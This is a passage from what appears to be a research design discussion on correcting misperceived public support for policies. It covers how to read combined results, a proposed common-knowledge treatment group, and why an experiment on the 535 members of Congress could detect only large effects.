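The combination of results would matter more than any single one. If estimates of public support rise and more people send messages, but their own views stay the same, misjudging the public had been keeping some people from sending them. If only the estimates rise, the misjudgement was real but made little difference, as seems to have happened with climate change. If people's own views change too, some people are probably basing their views on what others think. If the estimates were accurate to begin with, there was no misjudgement to correct.

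A third group could be used to test what common knowledge adds. Its members would see the same poll result and be told, truthfully, that everyone else in their group and their member of Congress were receiving it too. If they sent more messages than people who saw the result privately, knowing that others were receiving it would have an effect beyond that of the result itself.

Lawmakers would be harder to study this way, though their mistakes may matter most. Congress has 535 members, so an experiment on them could not reach 1,470 people per group and could detect only a very large effect.
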